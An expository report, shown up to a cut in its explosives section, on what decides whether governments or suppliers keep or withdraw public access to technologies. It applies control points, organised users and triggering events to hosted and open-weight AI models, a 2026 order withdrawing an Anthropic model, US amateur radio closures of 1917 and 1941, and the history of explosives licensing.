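# What determines whether public access to powerful technologies is sustained or withdrawn

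## What public access means and what might make it last

Public access to a technology is the ability of ordinary people and firms to get and use it without individual approval. Withdrawal is the removal of access that the public already had, whether by a law, an official order or a supplier's own decision. Governments and companies have sometimes withdrawn access to technologies, and sometimes opened ones they had restricted. The United States ordered its amateur radio operators off the air in 1917 and let them back on in 1919. Explosives were once sold in shops but came to require a licence. Strong encryption was once a munition under export control, which requires a government licence before listed goods, software or knowledge can be passed to foreigners, but it later became a mass product. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led the AI company Anthropic to switch off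 Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models, for all users worldwide.

No single theory explains why such episodes end differently. Scholars have written mostly about related questions, such as who can cut a country off from the banking system, why governments find pensions hard to abolish, and which disasters change the law. Their answers suggest seven factors that might decide whether public access lasts. These are control points, substitutes, organised users, dependence that grows with use, triggering events, legal rights and review, and a workable option between open and closed access.

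### What it takes to have access

Access has four parts, and a person can lose any one of them while keeping the rest. The law has to permit the use, a supplier has to be willing to serve the user, and ordinary buyers have to be able to afford the price. The fourth part is having a working copy that runs without a supplier. Someone who has one no longer needs a willing supplier but still needs legal permission. For example, American radio amateurs who owned complete stations in 1917 lost the right to switch them on. Someone who wants to identify a stranger from a photograph may have the money but find that the seller now deals only with police.

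*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction for AI systems, between release and access. A developer's release decision determines whether a system is available, but whether people can use it depends on access, which has three parts: resourcing (the computing hardware and money needed to run the system), technical usability (interfaces, programming tools and the skill they demand) and utility (such as whether the system works in the user's language or accepts images). A developer can therefore release a model to everyone and leave most people unable to run it. A simple chat page, by contrast, can bring in millions of people with no technical training, including some with bad intentions and little skill.

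### How access ends or narrows

A ban makes a use unlawful for the public as a whole, as the 1917 radio closure did. A licence keeps the technology lawful for people whom an official has approved. Many individuals may go on using it, as they do with explosives, but public access in the strict sense has ended because each of them now needs permission. A government or supplier can also leave the public with a degraded version. Until 2000, for example, the United States deliberately reduced the accuracy of the satellite navigation signal that civilians received. A supplier can also withdraw a technology without any law requiring it, as OpenAI did when it chose to retire GPT-4o, a chat model with devoted users.

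Delaying a release differs from withdrawing access because the public loses nothing it had. Some AI developers have given their strongest models to approved users first and to everyone else later or not at all. The difference matters politically because people who have never used a product have no habits to defend and are unlikely to know one another.

The legal form of a measure can also differ from its effect. The order about Claude Fable 5 was a licence requirement that covered foreigners. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so for some time the requirement worked as a ban on everybody.

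### Hosted and open-weight models

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and software that uses them to turn an input into an output. Once training has set the numbers, anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Users send requests through a chat page or a programming interface and receive the output, but never the weights. The provider can check who is asking, limit the volume, watch for misuse and block an account at any time. It can also replace the model without notice. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, conclude from the June 2026 order that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn at any moment, usually leaving customers with no remedy under their contracts. Business continuity plans had not covered this risk, because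 the provider has not failed and cannot fix the problem.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A provider can switch off a hosted model, but not copies of an open-weight model on private machines. The developer can remove the file from download sites, which makes it harder for newcomers to find, but existing copies keep working. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) stress in *Position Paper* that this permanence also means a single mistaken release anywhere creates a risk everywhere, indefinitely.

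This independence is expensive. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that in early 2025, running DeepSeek v3, then one of the best open-weight models, on one's own equipment took eight Nvidia H200 chips at roughly $32,000 each, or $256,000 before the cost of servers. The developer charged $1.10 per million tokens (fragments of words) for output from the same model on its own servers. Smaller models could run on a personal computer, with some loss of quality. Many people who use open-weight models will therefore go through a host, which can cut them off, though open weights give them the chance to move to another. Open weights secure access only to the versions already published, since a developer or its government can decide to keep the next one closed.

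### Control points and substitutes

A control point is a place in the supply of a technology where one party can cut off users, such as a licence office, a factory or a server. The fullest theory of how control points arise comes from international relations. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that economic networks tend to gather around a few hubs even when nobody plans it, because newcomers join where others already are and businesses save money by working through one intermediary. Their main example is SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. A group of European and American banks built it in the 1970s because they feared depending on a system owned by a rival, now called Citibank. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries relied on SWIFT.

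A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Besides having the hub on its territory, the state needs laws and agencies that allow it to give such orders. The United States, together with its European allies, could cut countries off from SWIFT. Much of the internet also runs through American companies, and the United States gathered intelligence over it on a huge scale, but had no legal means of forcing those companies to disconnect anyone.

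That contrast is instructive, but it rests on two histories, which Farrell and Newman present only as a check on plausibility. They also study states that coerce other states. A government that cuts off its own citizens has to face voters and courts, which a foreign target does not have on its side. Woodward and Rogoyski apply the idea to frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and find that it fits closely, with a handful of products and the cloud computing that serves them as the hub.

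This reasoning does not extend to oil, because so many sellers supply the world market that it has no single point of control. Substitutes should therefore be treated as a separate factor. A substitute is another product or source that gives a user roughly the same capability, and where good ones exist, closing one supplier achieves little. Threats to supply also encourage the development of substitutes, so a control point that its owner uses often may eventually stop working. When the United States excluded the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from its supply chains, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

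### Users who organise and users who depend

Whoever holds the control point still has to want to use it, and the users may object. The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason to expect most of them to stay quiet. His encyclopedia entry *collective action* (Olson 2008) sets out the argument, which he first made in 1965. When a large group shares an interest, each member benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, and no one person's help decides the result. Small groups escape the problem because they can reward members who contribute. Ostrom notes in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that the argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, it is too strong, since people do join campaigns that they could leave to others. It has held up better as a statement about who tends to win. Melnick, a political scientist, gives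 the example of clean air, where each of millions of citizens gains a little from regulation while relatively few companies bear its costs.

This suggests that access depends less on the number of users than on how the stakes are spread among them. Organised users, meaning people or firms who depend on a technology and can act together to defend it, may be a small part of the total. If a few banks need a technology badly enough to pay for lawyers and lobbyists, every hobbyist who uses it benefits for free.

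James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, asked in addition who gains from a rule. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of a book that Wilson edited, lists four patterns. Applied to the withdrawal of a technology, they look like this:

| Who bears the cost | Who gains | Wilson's name for the politics | A withdrawal of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people | Many people | Majoritarian | Casual users lose a tool and everyone is slightly safer |
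| A few | Many people | Entrepreneurial | Manufacturers lose a market and the public runs less risk |
| Many people | A few | Client | The public loses a tool that one favoured body keeps |
| A few | A few | Interest-group | One industry loses a technology and a rival takes its customers |

DeLong repeats an awkward question from another reviewer, Schuck, about what happens when nobody knows in advance where the costs and benefits will fall. This is usually the case with a new technology, so opponents and defenders of access argue as much about who will gain and lose as about whether the distribution is fair.

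Users can also organise to defend access they have been given. Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, reviews research on how public policies create their own supporters. For instance, American Civil War veterans formed an effective lobby after Congress made their pensions more generous, and then pressed for more. Pierson also describes a less visible mechanism, drawn from economists' work on technology. People who expect an arrangement to last learn skills for it, buy equipment and coordinate with others who have done the same. Each of these commitments makes the arrangement harder to change.

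His best evidence is a comparison of American and British pensions in the 1980s. American pensions were funded by current workers' contributions, so a move to private savings would have made one generation pay twice, for its parents and for itself. The Reagan administration could not overcome this obstacle. Britain had no mature scheme of this type, and the Thatcher government moved much of its pension provision to the private sector. The parallel with technology is loose, because pensions are a legal promise and a product usually is not. But a firm that has retrained its staff and rewritten its software around a technology would face a somewhat similar obstacle to giving it up.

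The technology scholar David Collingridge, who was worried about harm, reached a similar conclusion. In 1980 he described a dilemma: nobody can foresee a technology's social effects early in its life, but by the time the harmful ones appear, it has become "so much part of the whole economics and social fabric" that it is extremely hard to control (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By this reasoning, public access should become harder to withdraw the longer a technology is in use.

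The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the tension is real but not crippling. Industrial countries have since brought many risks under control late, especially where the physical cause was familiar, as with exhaust fumes, or where a few expert organisations ran the equipment, as in civil aviation. Control has worked worst where the harm depends on how people respond to an innovation, or where a technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. Regulators cleaned up the exhausts of millions of cars, and people kept driving. This suggests that public dependence on a technology may do much more to preserve access to it than to prevent its regulation.

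### Triggering events

A triggering event is an attack, accident, war or disclosure that prompts a decision about access. Political scientists usually call these focusing events, a term from John Kingdon's 1984 work. In Kingdon's account, three things develop more or less independently: problems that compete for attention, worked-out policies that someone wants adopted, and the political mood. Change becomes possible in the short windows when all three come together, and a disaster is one thing that can open a window.

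Thomas Birkland narrowed the idea of a focusing event so that others could measure it. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) report in *During Disaster* that his definition covers events that are sudden and fairly rare, that harm or threaten a particular place or community, and that officials and the public learn of at almost the same time. He calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will have any effect. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings in the United States repeatedly capture attention and seldom change the law. On bitterly contested issues, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem, and more attention intensifies the argument without ending the deadlock. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that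 groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event.

DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 did not fit the definition, because experts had expected such a pandemic and it spread over months. By the same reasoning, a technology that causes steady, low-level fraud would be less likely to be withdrawn suddenly than one used in a single spectacular attack, even if the fraud does more damage in total.

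Officials' incentives add to this. DeLong reports Wilson's finding that federal agencies often care most about avoiding catastrophe, and that each defines catastrophe in its own way. For the Food and Drug Administration, it was approving a drug that deformed babies. Patients who died because a drug was still awaiting approval did not count in the same way. An official who leaves a dangerous technology open can expect blame after an attack. If the official closes it, the people who would have benefited are much harder to identify.

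### Legal rights and a middle option

If people have a right to use a technology, or a court can review an order against it, authorities find it slower and harder to withdraw access. Such limits are part of what Farrell and Newman describe in the internet half of their comparison. They add that laws imposing these limits tend to last, because people at home fear that a power created for use against foreigners will one day be used against them.

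But judicial review can be weak in practice. DeLong describes an American legal tradition in which judges presumed that agencies were experts and barely examined their policy choices, long after scholars had stopped believing in neutral expertise. Review can also come too late, since an order can take effect in hours and a lawsuit may last months. Legal rights also don't always favour the user. ChatGPT went offline in Italy in 2023 after the national data-protection authority intervened over the rights of people whose personal data the system had used.

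The last factor is whether anyone has prepared a proposal between open and closed access. In Kingdon's theory, decision-makers turn to existing proposals when a window for policy change opens. A ban therefore has an advantage if it is the only finished proposal. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the strongest proposals as well thought out, technically viable and easy to carry out.

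Kembery and colleagues offer a vocabulary for intermediate proposals on AI access. They divide access into aspects of a model (its weights, its code, its training data), styles of use (asking it questions, inspecting it, retraining it) and groups of users (the public, researchers, auditors, governments). A developer might let everyone ask questions, let selected researchers inspect the weights and let nobody outside retrain the model. Tiered access is one such arrangement, giving different users different levels of capability, usually after vetting. The developer must also be technically able to enforce the tiers. The order on Claude Fable 5 left Americans free to use the model, but the distinction between Americans and other users failed because Anthropic had no quick way to apply it.

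### Where the factors point in opposite directions

Wide use is the clearest example of a factor that both protects access and threatens it. Each additional user makes withdrawal more disruptive, because more skills, investments and habits would be wasted. But Solaiman and colleagues observe that the number of potential malicious actors rises with the scale of access, as does the number of people who benefit, and that a larger public is harder for the provider to monitor. Popularity may therefore protect a technology while nothing goes wrong, but also make a triggering event more likely. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much damage one misuser can do. The case for keeping access is stronger if serious harm would take thousands of misusers than if one could cause it, even when most users are harmless.

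Substitutes can either protect public access to a technology or make it easier to withdraw. Withdrawal is pointless when the people the authority fears can switch to a substitute. But ordinary users who can switch lose little, so they have less reason to protest. A supplier who retires a product while selling a newer one relies on users switching rather than protesting.

A control point makes it easy to withdraw a technology, which can also make it easier to release. A company or government risks less by opening a technology to the public if it can reverse the decision, and has a reason to hold back if it can't. Hosted models may therefore reach more people, though those people can lose access more easily. Open weights give lasting access, but only to the models that developers are willing to publish.

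A middle option between full access and none can preserve some access that would otherwise have ended, or restrict access that would otherwise have continued in full. Which of these it did depends on what the authority would have done without that option, and the record does not always show this.

The nine cases that follow were chosen to differ in outcome. Some closures lasted, some ended, and in some cases the public gained access it had not had before. That variety helps in comparing the factors, but the cases can't be used to estimate how often withdrawal happens, because they leave out technologies that nobody ever tried to restrict. Pierson makes the same complaint about research on policy feedback, where persuasive examples are easy to find and statements about frequency are rare. With seven factors and only nine cases, more than one explanation will often fit the same outcome. The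 most useful evidence is therefore what happened within each case, and in what order: who could cut access, who objected, and what had changed just before the decision.

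## Amateur radio, closed in 1917 and reopened in 1919

Amateur radio operators experiment with radio and contact one another from private stations as a hobby. Early operators sent Morse code, often on home-built equipment. Until late 1912 an American could put up a transmitter anywhere without a licence, as White notes in *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)*. But all stations shared the same airwaves, and the equipment of the time separated signals poorly, so each new transmitter made it harder for everyone else to hear.

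The US Navy complained about interference from amateurs for a decade. Howeth (1963) writes in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* that many amateurs deliberately interfered with government and commercial messages. In *Annual Reports of the Navy Department for the Fiscal Year 1909*, Meyer and Cowles (1909) asked for laws to govern all wireless stations, because a careless or stupid operator could deprive a sinking ship of its chance of rescue. Commercial stations also caused interference. The same volume blames them for a growing amount of it at the Navy's yard on Puget Sound, and Howeth writes that commercial operators tried to stop one another from transmitting.

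The bill that became the Radio Act of 1912 at first made no provision for amateur transmitters. Congress amended it to recognise them but generally confined them to a wavelength of 200 metres, a limit the magazine editor Hugo Gernsback claimed he was the first to suggest. Engineers then believed that long waves travelled furthest, so the amateurs received a part of the spectrum hardly anyone else wanted. It turned out to be much better than expected, and by 1921 amateurs had sent signals across the Atlantic, as White recounts in *Amateur Radio After World War One (1919-1925)*.

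Strictly speaking, the Act ended public access to transmitting, since each amateur now needed a licence from the Department of Commerce. Anyone who passed an examination and kept to the technical limits could get one, and listening needed no licence. But every licence carried a condition, quoted in The Electrical Experimenter's *War and the Radio Amateur*, that the President could close any station or hand it to a government department in time of war or "public peril".

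The 200-metre limit also gave amateurs a reason to organise. A short-range station could reach distant places only if others relayed its messages, which required agreed routes and schedules. The American Radio Relay League, founded in 1914 and led by the inventor Hiram Percy Maxim, arranged these. By 1917 it had more than 3,000 members and a magazine, QST.

### The closure of April 1917

The Navy wanted control of radio before the United States entered the First World War. In January 1917, Congress held hearings on Representative Joshua Alexander's bill to extend government control over commercial stations. Howeth reports that the League surprised the other amateur associations, which opposed the bill, by supporting it. On 30 March, Daniels (1917), in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to Congress*, called private stations a serious menace to American neutrality and argued that the power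 to close them when war broke out was not enough.

War came a week later, and the government already had the power to close amateur stations. President Wilson's order of 6 April, the State Department's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), relied on the 1912 Act and directed the Navy to take over the stations it needed and close the rest. QST's *War!* (1917) printed the notice that naval officers sent to amateurs, which required them to lower their aerials to the ground, disconnect their equipment and return a form confirming this. The order covered receivers as well as transmitters. On 16 April the Navy suspended all licences for the rest of the war and threatened to confiscate any station it found working.

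Nobody seems to have known exactly how many people this affected. The Navy Department's annual report for 1917 lists 53 commercial stations taken over and 28 closed, but says only that "thousands" of amateur stations were closed. QST wrote of tens of thousands of people taking down their aerials. Both could be right, since people who only listened had never needed a licence and so appeared on no register.

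Enforcement varied from city to city. *Shut Down and Called Up*, a history by an amateur with the call sign W2PA, describes how the county sheriff and local police closed more than 300 stations in Buffalo by mid-April. In Baltimore, the amateurs' own club helped seal more than 235, some while their owners were out, and met no opposition. The club claimed that nobody had yet closed any stations in Washington and that some in Philadelphia were still operating. *Guarding the Ether During the War* (Boucheron, 1919) explains that naval operators also listened from stations around the country and traced signals they could not identify.

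The amateurs owned their stations outright, so the government controlled access through its legal authority. It could enforce that authority because transmissions can be detected and outdoor aerials are easy to see. A receiver with a hidden aerial is much harder to find, so the ban on listening depended heavily on the amateurs' cooperation and on reports from their neighbours. In Philadelphia, police and Secret Service officers investigated one amateur after a neighbour reported suspicious noises, which came from a buzzer the amateur used to practise Morse code.

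The League did not contest the order. It had already offered to help the government, including by finding secret stations, and in July 1917 it began a drive to recruit 2,000 operators for the armed forces. In its annual report for 1916, the Navy had described its shortage of radio operators as a continuing handicap and praised the amateurs who had volunteered for an emergency. Amateurs who could already read Morse code had a head start on other recruits, though the Navy still sent many of them to its new radio schools, the largest of which was at Harvard.

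This success nearly ended the League. So many readers joined the armed forces that QST stopped publication after its September 1917 issue. Memberships lapsed, and when the directors began to meet again in the spring of 1919, they had $33.

### The attempt to make Navy control permanent

Daniels used the war to get much of what Congress had not given him. The Navy bought the coastal stations of the Marconi company, the dominant commercial operator, and those of the Federal Telegraph Company. But Marconi would be free to build new stations once the Navy's wartime powers ended, so a month after the armistice of November 1918, Daniels asked Congress for a law to make the Navy's control permanent.

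The House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries' *Government Control of Radio Communication* (1918) covers five days of hearings that December. Daniels praised the Navy's foresight in buying the stations. Representative Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused him of spending public money on a monopoly that Congress had never approved. On the last day, according to the newspaper report *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill*, the only witness who supported the bill was a student of physics who thought the government would treat inventors more fairly. Private companies, equipment manufacturers and the Radio Club of America spoke against it. The club also asked that, if the bill passed, Congress license amateurs to send and receive anywhere more than five miles from a naval station.

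The League's objection was narrower than Marconi's, contesting only the threat to amateurs and not Navy ownership of commercial radio. Maxim had persuaded the sponsors of an earlier bill to exempt amateurs, but this bill had no exemption. Because QST was not being published, the League mailed cards to every licensed amateur asking for support. It addressed them to "any member of the family" because so many amateurs were away on military service. Letters and telegrams reached Washington from across the country, some from the families of amateurs who had died in the war, and Maxim testified in person.

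On 16 January 1919 the committee voted unanimously to set the bill aside, and never took it up again. Maxim credited the League, writing in the November 1919 issue of QST that the pressure on Congress was so strong and so reasonable that the committee refused to send the bill forward. Howeth, a retired naval officer, says that the Marconi company led the opposition and that the Navy had largely satisfied the amateurs with an amendment during the hearings. He also stresses the elections of November 1918, in which the Republicans, who favoured private industry, won both houses.

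Howeth's explanation is more convincing for the bill as a whole. Marconi stood to lose its American business, whereas the amateurs wanted only an exemption, and Maxim was writing to persuade readers to join. The elections could have had only an indirect effect, because the newly elected members had not taken their seats when the committee voted. The amendment is better evidence of the League's influence. The Navy thought the amateurs worth appeasing, so they might have kept some access even if the bill had passed. They also benefited from the bill's failure, though a much richer company had led the opposition for its own reasons.

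### The return of receiving and transmitting

Amateurs stayed off the air after the bill's defeat because the wartime order was still in force. On 12 April 1919 the Navy unexpectedly announced that they could listen again from 15 April. In the June issue of QST (1919), the League told its members that they could not transmit until the President proclaimed a state of peace. Listeners needed no licence, so the public had full access to receiving again five months after the armistice.

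Amateurs waited almost six months more for permission to transmit. In July Daniels again asked Congress for a Navy monopoly, this time over ship-to-shore and international radio. The reopening expected on 1 August did not happen. Canadian amateurs had been transmitting since 1 May, which made it hard to argue that the war still required silence. Daniels gave no reason for the delay, but the League suspected that he wanted a new law before he lost his wartime powers.

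The League sent a committee to see William Greene, who now chaired the House committee that had set aside the Navy's bill. Greene first introduced a resolution asking the Navy to explain why amateur radio was still closed. When nothing happened, he introduced another directing the Secretary of the Navy to remove the restrictions. According to QST, the ban ended within a month of his taking up the case. White dates the end to 1 October 1919. ARRL's *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I*, a much later League summary, gives November, but the League had added a page to its October magazine announcing that the ban was off.

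All the old amateur licences had expired, so their holders had to apply again, and most had to take a new examination. Because the Department of Commerce was short of clerks, its inspectors could assign a call sign and let an amateur start operating before the station licence arrived.

### The League or the end of the war

The amateurs may have been allowed back in 1919 because the emergency was over or because they had organised. The order of events helps to distinguish between these explanations.

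The end of the fighting was clearly necessary for amateur radio to reopen. In April 1917 the League had thousands of paying members and a magazine at its largest size, and it accepted the closure without resisting. In the winter of 1918–19 it had no magazine and almost no money, and its members were still forbidden to switch on their sets, yet it helped to defeat a government bill. By then the armistice had removed the strongest argument against amateur radio.

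The end of the war explains the timing less well. The fighting stopped eleven months before amateurs could transmit, and the United States did not formally end its state of war with Germany until July 1921. The Navy's own rule would have kept amateurs off the air until then, another 21 months. Pressure from Greene and the League is the most likely reason the Navy gave way early, but it is uncertain how much time that pressure saved. The Navy had come close to reopening amateur radio in August, and in July the President had approved the return of commercial stations to their owners in March 1920. Without the League, amateurs might have waited only until that March.

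It is harder to judge how much the amateurs' military usefulness helped them. The Navy had praised them as a reserve in 1916 and recruited them in 1917, but it still sought a monopoly in 1918. It had also learned to train operators in its own schools. The amateurs' usefulness probably mattered more to Congress, where members were hearing from the families of men who had served. The Navy became friendlier to amateurs as a monopoly became less likely. In August 1919 it announced nightly code-practice messages for them from its Great Lakes station, though it still forbade them to transmit. White interprets such broadcasts as an effort to keep a ready reserve of operators interested in radio.

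Maxim concluded that organisation protected amateurs. In the November 1919 QST he complained about those who would not join but would accept the results of other people's work, the free-rider problem that Olson later made famous. But this protection was limited. In January 1922 the Department of Commerce "temporarily" banned amateurs from broadcasting entertainment, which commercial stations were beginning to do, and never lifted the ban. There was no war and the League was much stronger than in 1919, but this time amateurs were divided. QST had welcomed amateur broadcasting but expressed concern about its poor quality, and listeners who wanted music could turn to the commercial stations.

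### The Second World War

In December 1941, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Federal Communications Commission, the civilian agency that by then licensed radio, ordered amateurs off the air again. This order was narrower than the 1917 closure because people could still listen. By 1941 most American households owned a radio and the government relied on broadcasting to reach them, so banning receivers would have been far more disruptive than in 1917.

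Some amateurs could also keep transmitting through the War Emergency Radio Service, which the Commission created in June 1942 to let local authorities run short-range civil defence stations on very high frequencies. Amateurs supplied many of the operators and much of the equipment. The service kept their skills and some of their equipment in use, but it did not preserve public access, because the licence belonged to the town or county and nobody could use the service for private conversation or experiments.

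Amateurs regained their first band in August 1945, about a week after Japan announced its surrender, and several more that November, without waiting for a peace treaty or a resolution in Congress. It may have helped that the League was well established by then and that amateurs had again served as trained operators. The clearest difference from 1919 is that no department had used the war to seek a permanent monopoly of radio. Nobody in power wanted to keep the amateurs off the air, so the end of the fighting was enough to bring them back. They had needed a campaign in 1919 because the official who could lift the ban hoped to replace it with a law.

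## Explosives, from shop counter to licence

In 1917, the year the Navy shut down private radio, Congress began requiring a licence to buy explosives. Until then, most Americans who had the money could buy them with few restrictions. *About Our Industry*, a short history by the Institute of Makers of Explosives, describes how Americans in the early 1800s used black powder to break rock, clear farmland and build infrastructure. Dynamite, a safer product, followed in the 1860s.

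A few states regulated sales of explosives, but Van H. Manning, director of the federal Bureau of Mines, thought most of their rules too weak. According to *Government Is Active in Safeguarding Explosives*, a newspaper account of Manning's report on the war years, a criminal could obtain any quantity and face very few questions. Careless storage was also a danger. Miners in many states took explosives home. It was not unusual for a single lodging house to hold 60 to 80 pounds, and some of these houses blew up with everyone inside. Manning's bureau found as much as 10,000 pounds stored in the middle of a town.

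### Two wartime licences

An Act approved on 6 October 1917 made it an offence to make, sell, buy or possess explosives without a licence while the United States was at war (U.S. Congress, 1917). Local officials issued buyers' licences for 25 cents. Applicants had to swear to their birthplace, their business and their recent purchases, and the Bureau of Mines could refuse anyone it had reason to think disloyal. Workmen at a mine or quarry did not need their own licences. A licensed foreman could give each of them the explosives the job required, and had to make sure they returned any left over.

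Licensing was much milder than the treatment of the radio amateurs, because work with explosives could continue. It did make misuse harder. Manning described one man who needed two months to make a bomb because he could no longer simply buy powder. In Kansas and Alabama, mine operators began to issue explosives at the mine, and as a result far fewer miners kept them at home.

The Act was due to lapse once the Senate ratified peace. Unlike the Secretary of the Navy, Manning did not ask for permanent powers in his report. He hoped the states would write stricter laws of their own, and some had begun to.

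Less than three weeks after Pearl Harbor, U.S. Congress (1941) restored federal licensing by amending the old Act. The amendment dropped the words "in time of war" from the title and let the President apply the rules in a national emergency as well. Officials could now refuse people who lacked experience or seemed unreliable, as well as the disloyal. The foreman's licence and the 25-cent fee stayed. But every licence would still expire when the war ended or the President suspended the rules. Congress had twice treated licensing as a wartime precaution and left the states to regulate peacetime buyers.

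### The bombings of 1969 and 1970

In July 1970 Senator John McClellan opened hearings on a wave of bombings, many of which he blamed on political extremists. He pointed out in his opening statement that some states banned firecrackers but let people buy dynamite easily (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Riots, Civil and Criminal Disorders*, 1970).

At the subcommittee's request, the Treasury had counted bombings across the country from 1 January 1969 to 15 April 1970. Members of the House cited totals of 4,330 bombings, 1,475 attempts and more than 35,000 threats, with 43 people killed and 384 injured (Williams, 1971, *Organized Crime Control Act of 1970*).

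These figures made the case for licensing look stronger than it was. Liberation News Service's *Boom Power!*, an article from the time, breaks the total down into 975 explosive bombings and 3,355 incendiary ones. More than three-quarters were therefore fire attacks, which requiring a licence to buy dynamite would not have prevented. Police could not attribute 64 per cent of cases, and they attributed just over half of the rest to campus disturbances.

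That March, President Nixon had already proposed longer sentences, new federal crimes and the death penalty where someone died (Nixon, 1970, *Statement About Legislative Proposals Concerning Explosives*). Congress added a licence to buy explosives, which he had not asked for. McClellan called explosives manufacturers, among other groups, to testify, and the Institute of Makers of Explosives gave the subcommittee a suggested code of regulations. The industry evidently expected some regulation and wanted a say in it.

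Nixon signed the Organized Crime Control Act on 15 October 1970 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Crime Control Act of 1970*). Title XI, on explosives, required every manufacturer, importer and dealer to hold a federal licence, and users who obtained explosives through interstate commerce to hold a permit. These rules had no expiry date. People who bought and used explosives within one state still needed no federal permit, so the public kept some access where state law allowed it.

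The Safe Explosives Act of 2002 closed that gap. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of the Safe Explosives Act* (2003), the Act's main purpose was to require a federal licence or permit from everyone who wants explosives, "even for limited use". The House report on the bill referred to the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the attackers had used aircraft rather than explosives.

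The Act created a one-year limited permit for occasional buyers. The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) planned to charge $25 for it. Applicants for any licence or permit had to supply photographs and fingerprints of the people in charge and name every employee who would handle explosives, so that ATF could check them all. ATF's *Safe Explosives Act FAQs* (2003) lists three more groups that the Act barred: most foreigners, people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces, and Americans who had renounced their citizenship.

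### Why this licence lasted

The wartime licences ended because Congress had provided for their expiry, whereas Title XI was permanent. A war also ends on a known date, after which people can reasonably ask for their old freedoms back, but nobody could say when the bombings were over. Congress can still repeal a permanent law if enough people want it to, so the lack of demand for repeal also needs explaining.

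Fewer ordinary people probably used dynamite by 1970. Farmers had used explosives to clear land, and most fields need clearing only once. The Senate's explosives bill that year made concessions to sportsmen who loaded their own ammunition or fired antique guns. The Senate Judiciary Committee's later account of the bill doesn't mention farmers, but the committee was writing about gunpowder and had little reason to mention them.

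People who lost the right to buy dynamite could usually still get blasting done without buying explosives themselves. A landowner, for example, can hire a licensed contractor to remove a boulder. The foreman's licence of 1917 worked on a similar principle, and under the 2002 Act an employer still obtains the permit and names the staff it covers. Radio amateurs had no such alternative in 1917, because the point of their hobby was to operate the set themselves.

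The licence also left industry well supplied. According to ATF, the United States consumed 6.7 billion pounds of explosives in 2013 and had a little over 10,440 licence and permit holders. That averages roughly 640,000 pounds per holder, though holders include manufacturers and dealers as well as users. Mining and construction companies, the users best able to lobby, had little reason to fight a system that let them keep working, and they may have benefited because it kept untrained buyers away from explosives.

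### The exemption for black powder

Hobbyists who shot antique guns fared better than other private buyers. They needed black powder, and Title XI let anyone hold up to five pounds of it without a permit. They considered this too little, and in 1973 Senator Birch Bayh introduced a bill to remove the limit for sporting use.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Amendments of 1973 to Federal Laws Relating to Explosives* (1973) sets out shooters' complaints about the new rules. Dealers who had stocked powder as a courtesy to customers stopped because of them, and the price rose from $1.50 a pound in 1970 to $7. A shooter with a permit for a larger amount had to become a licensed dealer to pass any on, even to relatives or fellow club members. A shooting club could not easily buy powder for its members the way a mine could buy for its workers.

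The shooters were well organised. The National Muzzle Loading Rifle Association had more than 17,500 members, and the National Rifle Association, which supported the bill, had over a million. They could also point to harmless traditions, such as the cannon that orchestras fire in Tchaikovsky's "1812 Overture".

Treasury officials opposed the bill but could not tell the committee how many criminal cases had involved commercially made black powder. They put the share of reported bombs containing black powder at 18 per cent, while a data centre run by an association of police chiefs put it at about 4 per cent. Neither source separated commercial powder from home-made, and the committee believed that most of the bombers had made their own powder.

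The committee also argued that the existing limit had not worked, because reports of black powder bombs rose from 50 in the eight months before it took effect to 71 in the eight months after. But reports of all bombs rose from 1,261 to 1,918 over the same period, so black powder's share hardly changed and the comparison is poor evidence for either side. Senator Edward Kennedy, who dissented, answered that five pounds was enough for about 440 shots from a medium-bore gun, that a permit for a single purchase cost only $2, and that production of the powder had begun to fall before the Act.

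The House replaced the unlimited exemption with one of 50 pounds, and the Senate passed the bill 78 to 8. The White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 1083 Amend Law Relating to Explosives* (1975), a file of advice to President Ford, records that the Treasury wanted a veto. According to one memo, many people saw the exemption as a bellwether for gun control, and Bayh had sponsored it while seeking re-election. According to another, its backers were the same people who opposed gun control. The shooters therefore had much more political influence than their numbers alone would have given them. Ford signed the bill in January 1975, and the 50-pound exemption still appears in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020).

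The Justice Department had dropped its objection only because it expected ATF to make buyers identify themselves on a form. In 1982 ATF abolished the form and told dealers they no longer had to keep records of exempt sales. According to ATF's current guidance, dealers still need a federal licence to sell black powder in any quantity, but their sporting customers do not.

### The unfinished rule on ammonium nitrate

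Ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, was the main explosive in the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. Congress did not order the Department of Homeland Security to regulate its sale until December 2007. Congressional staff told ABC News that objections from the farm lobby had weakened the original bill.

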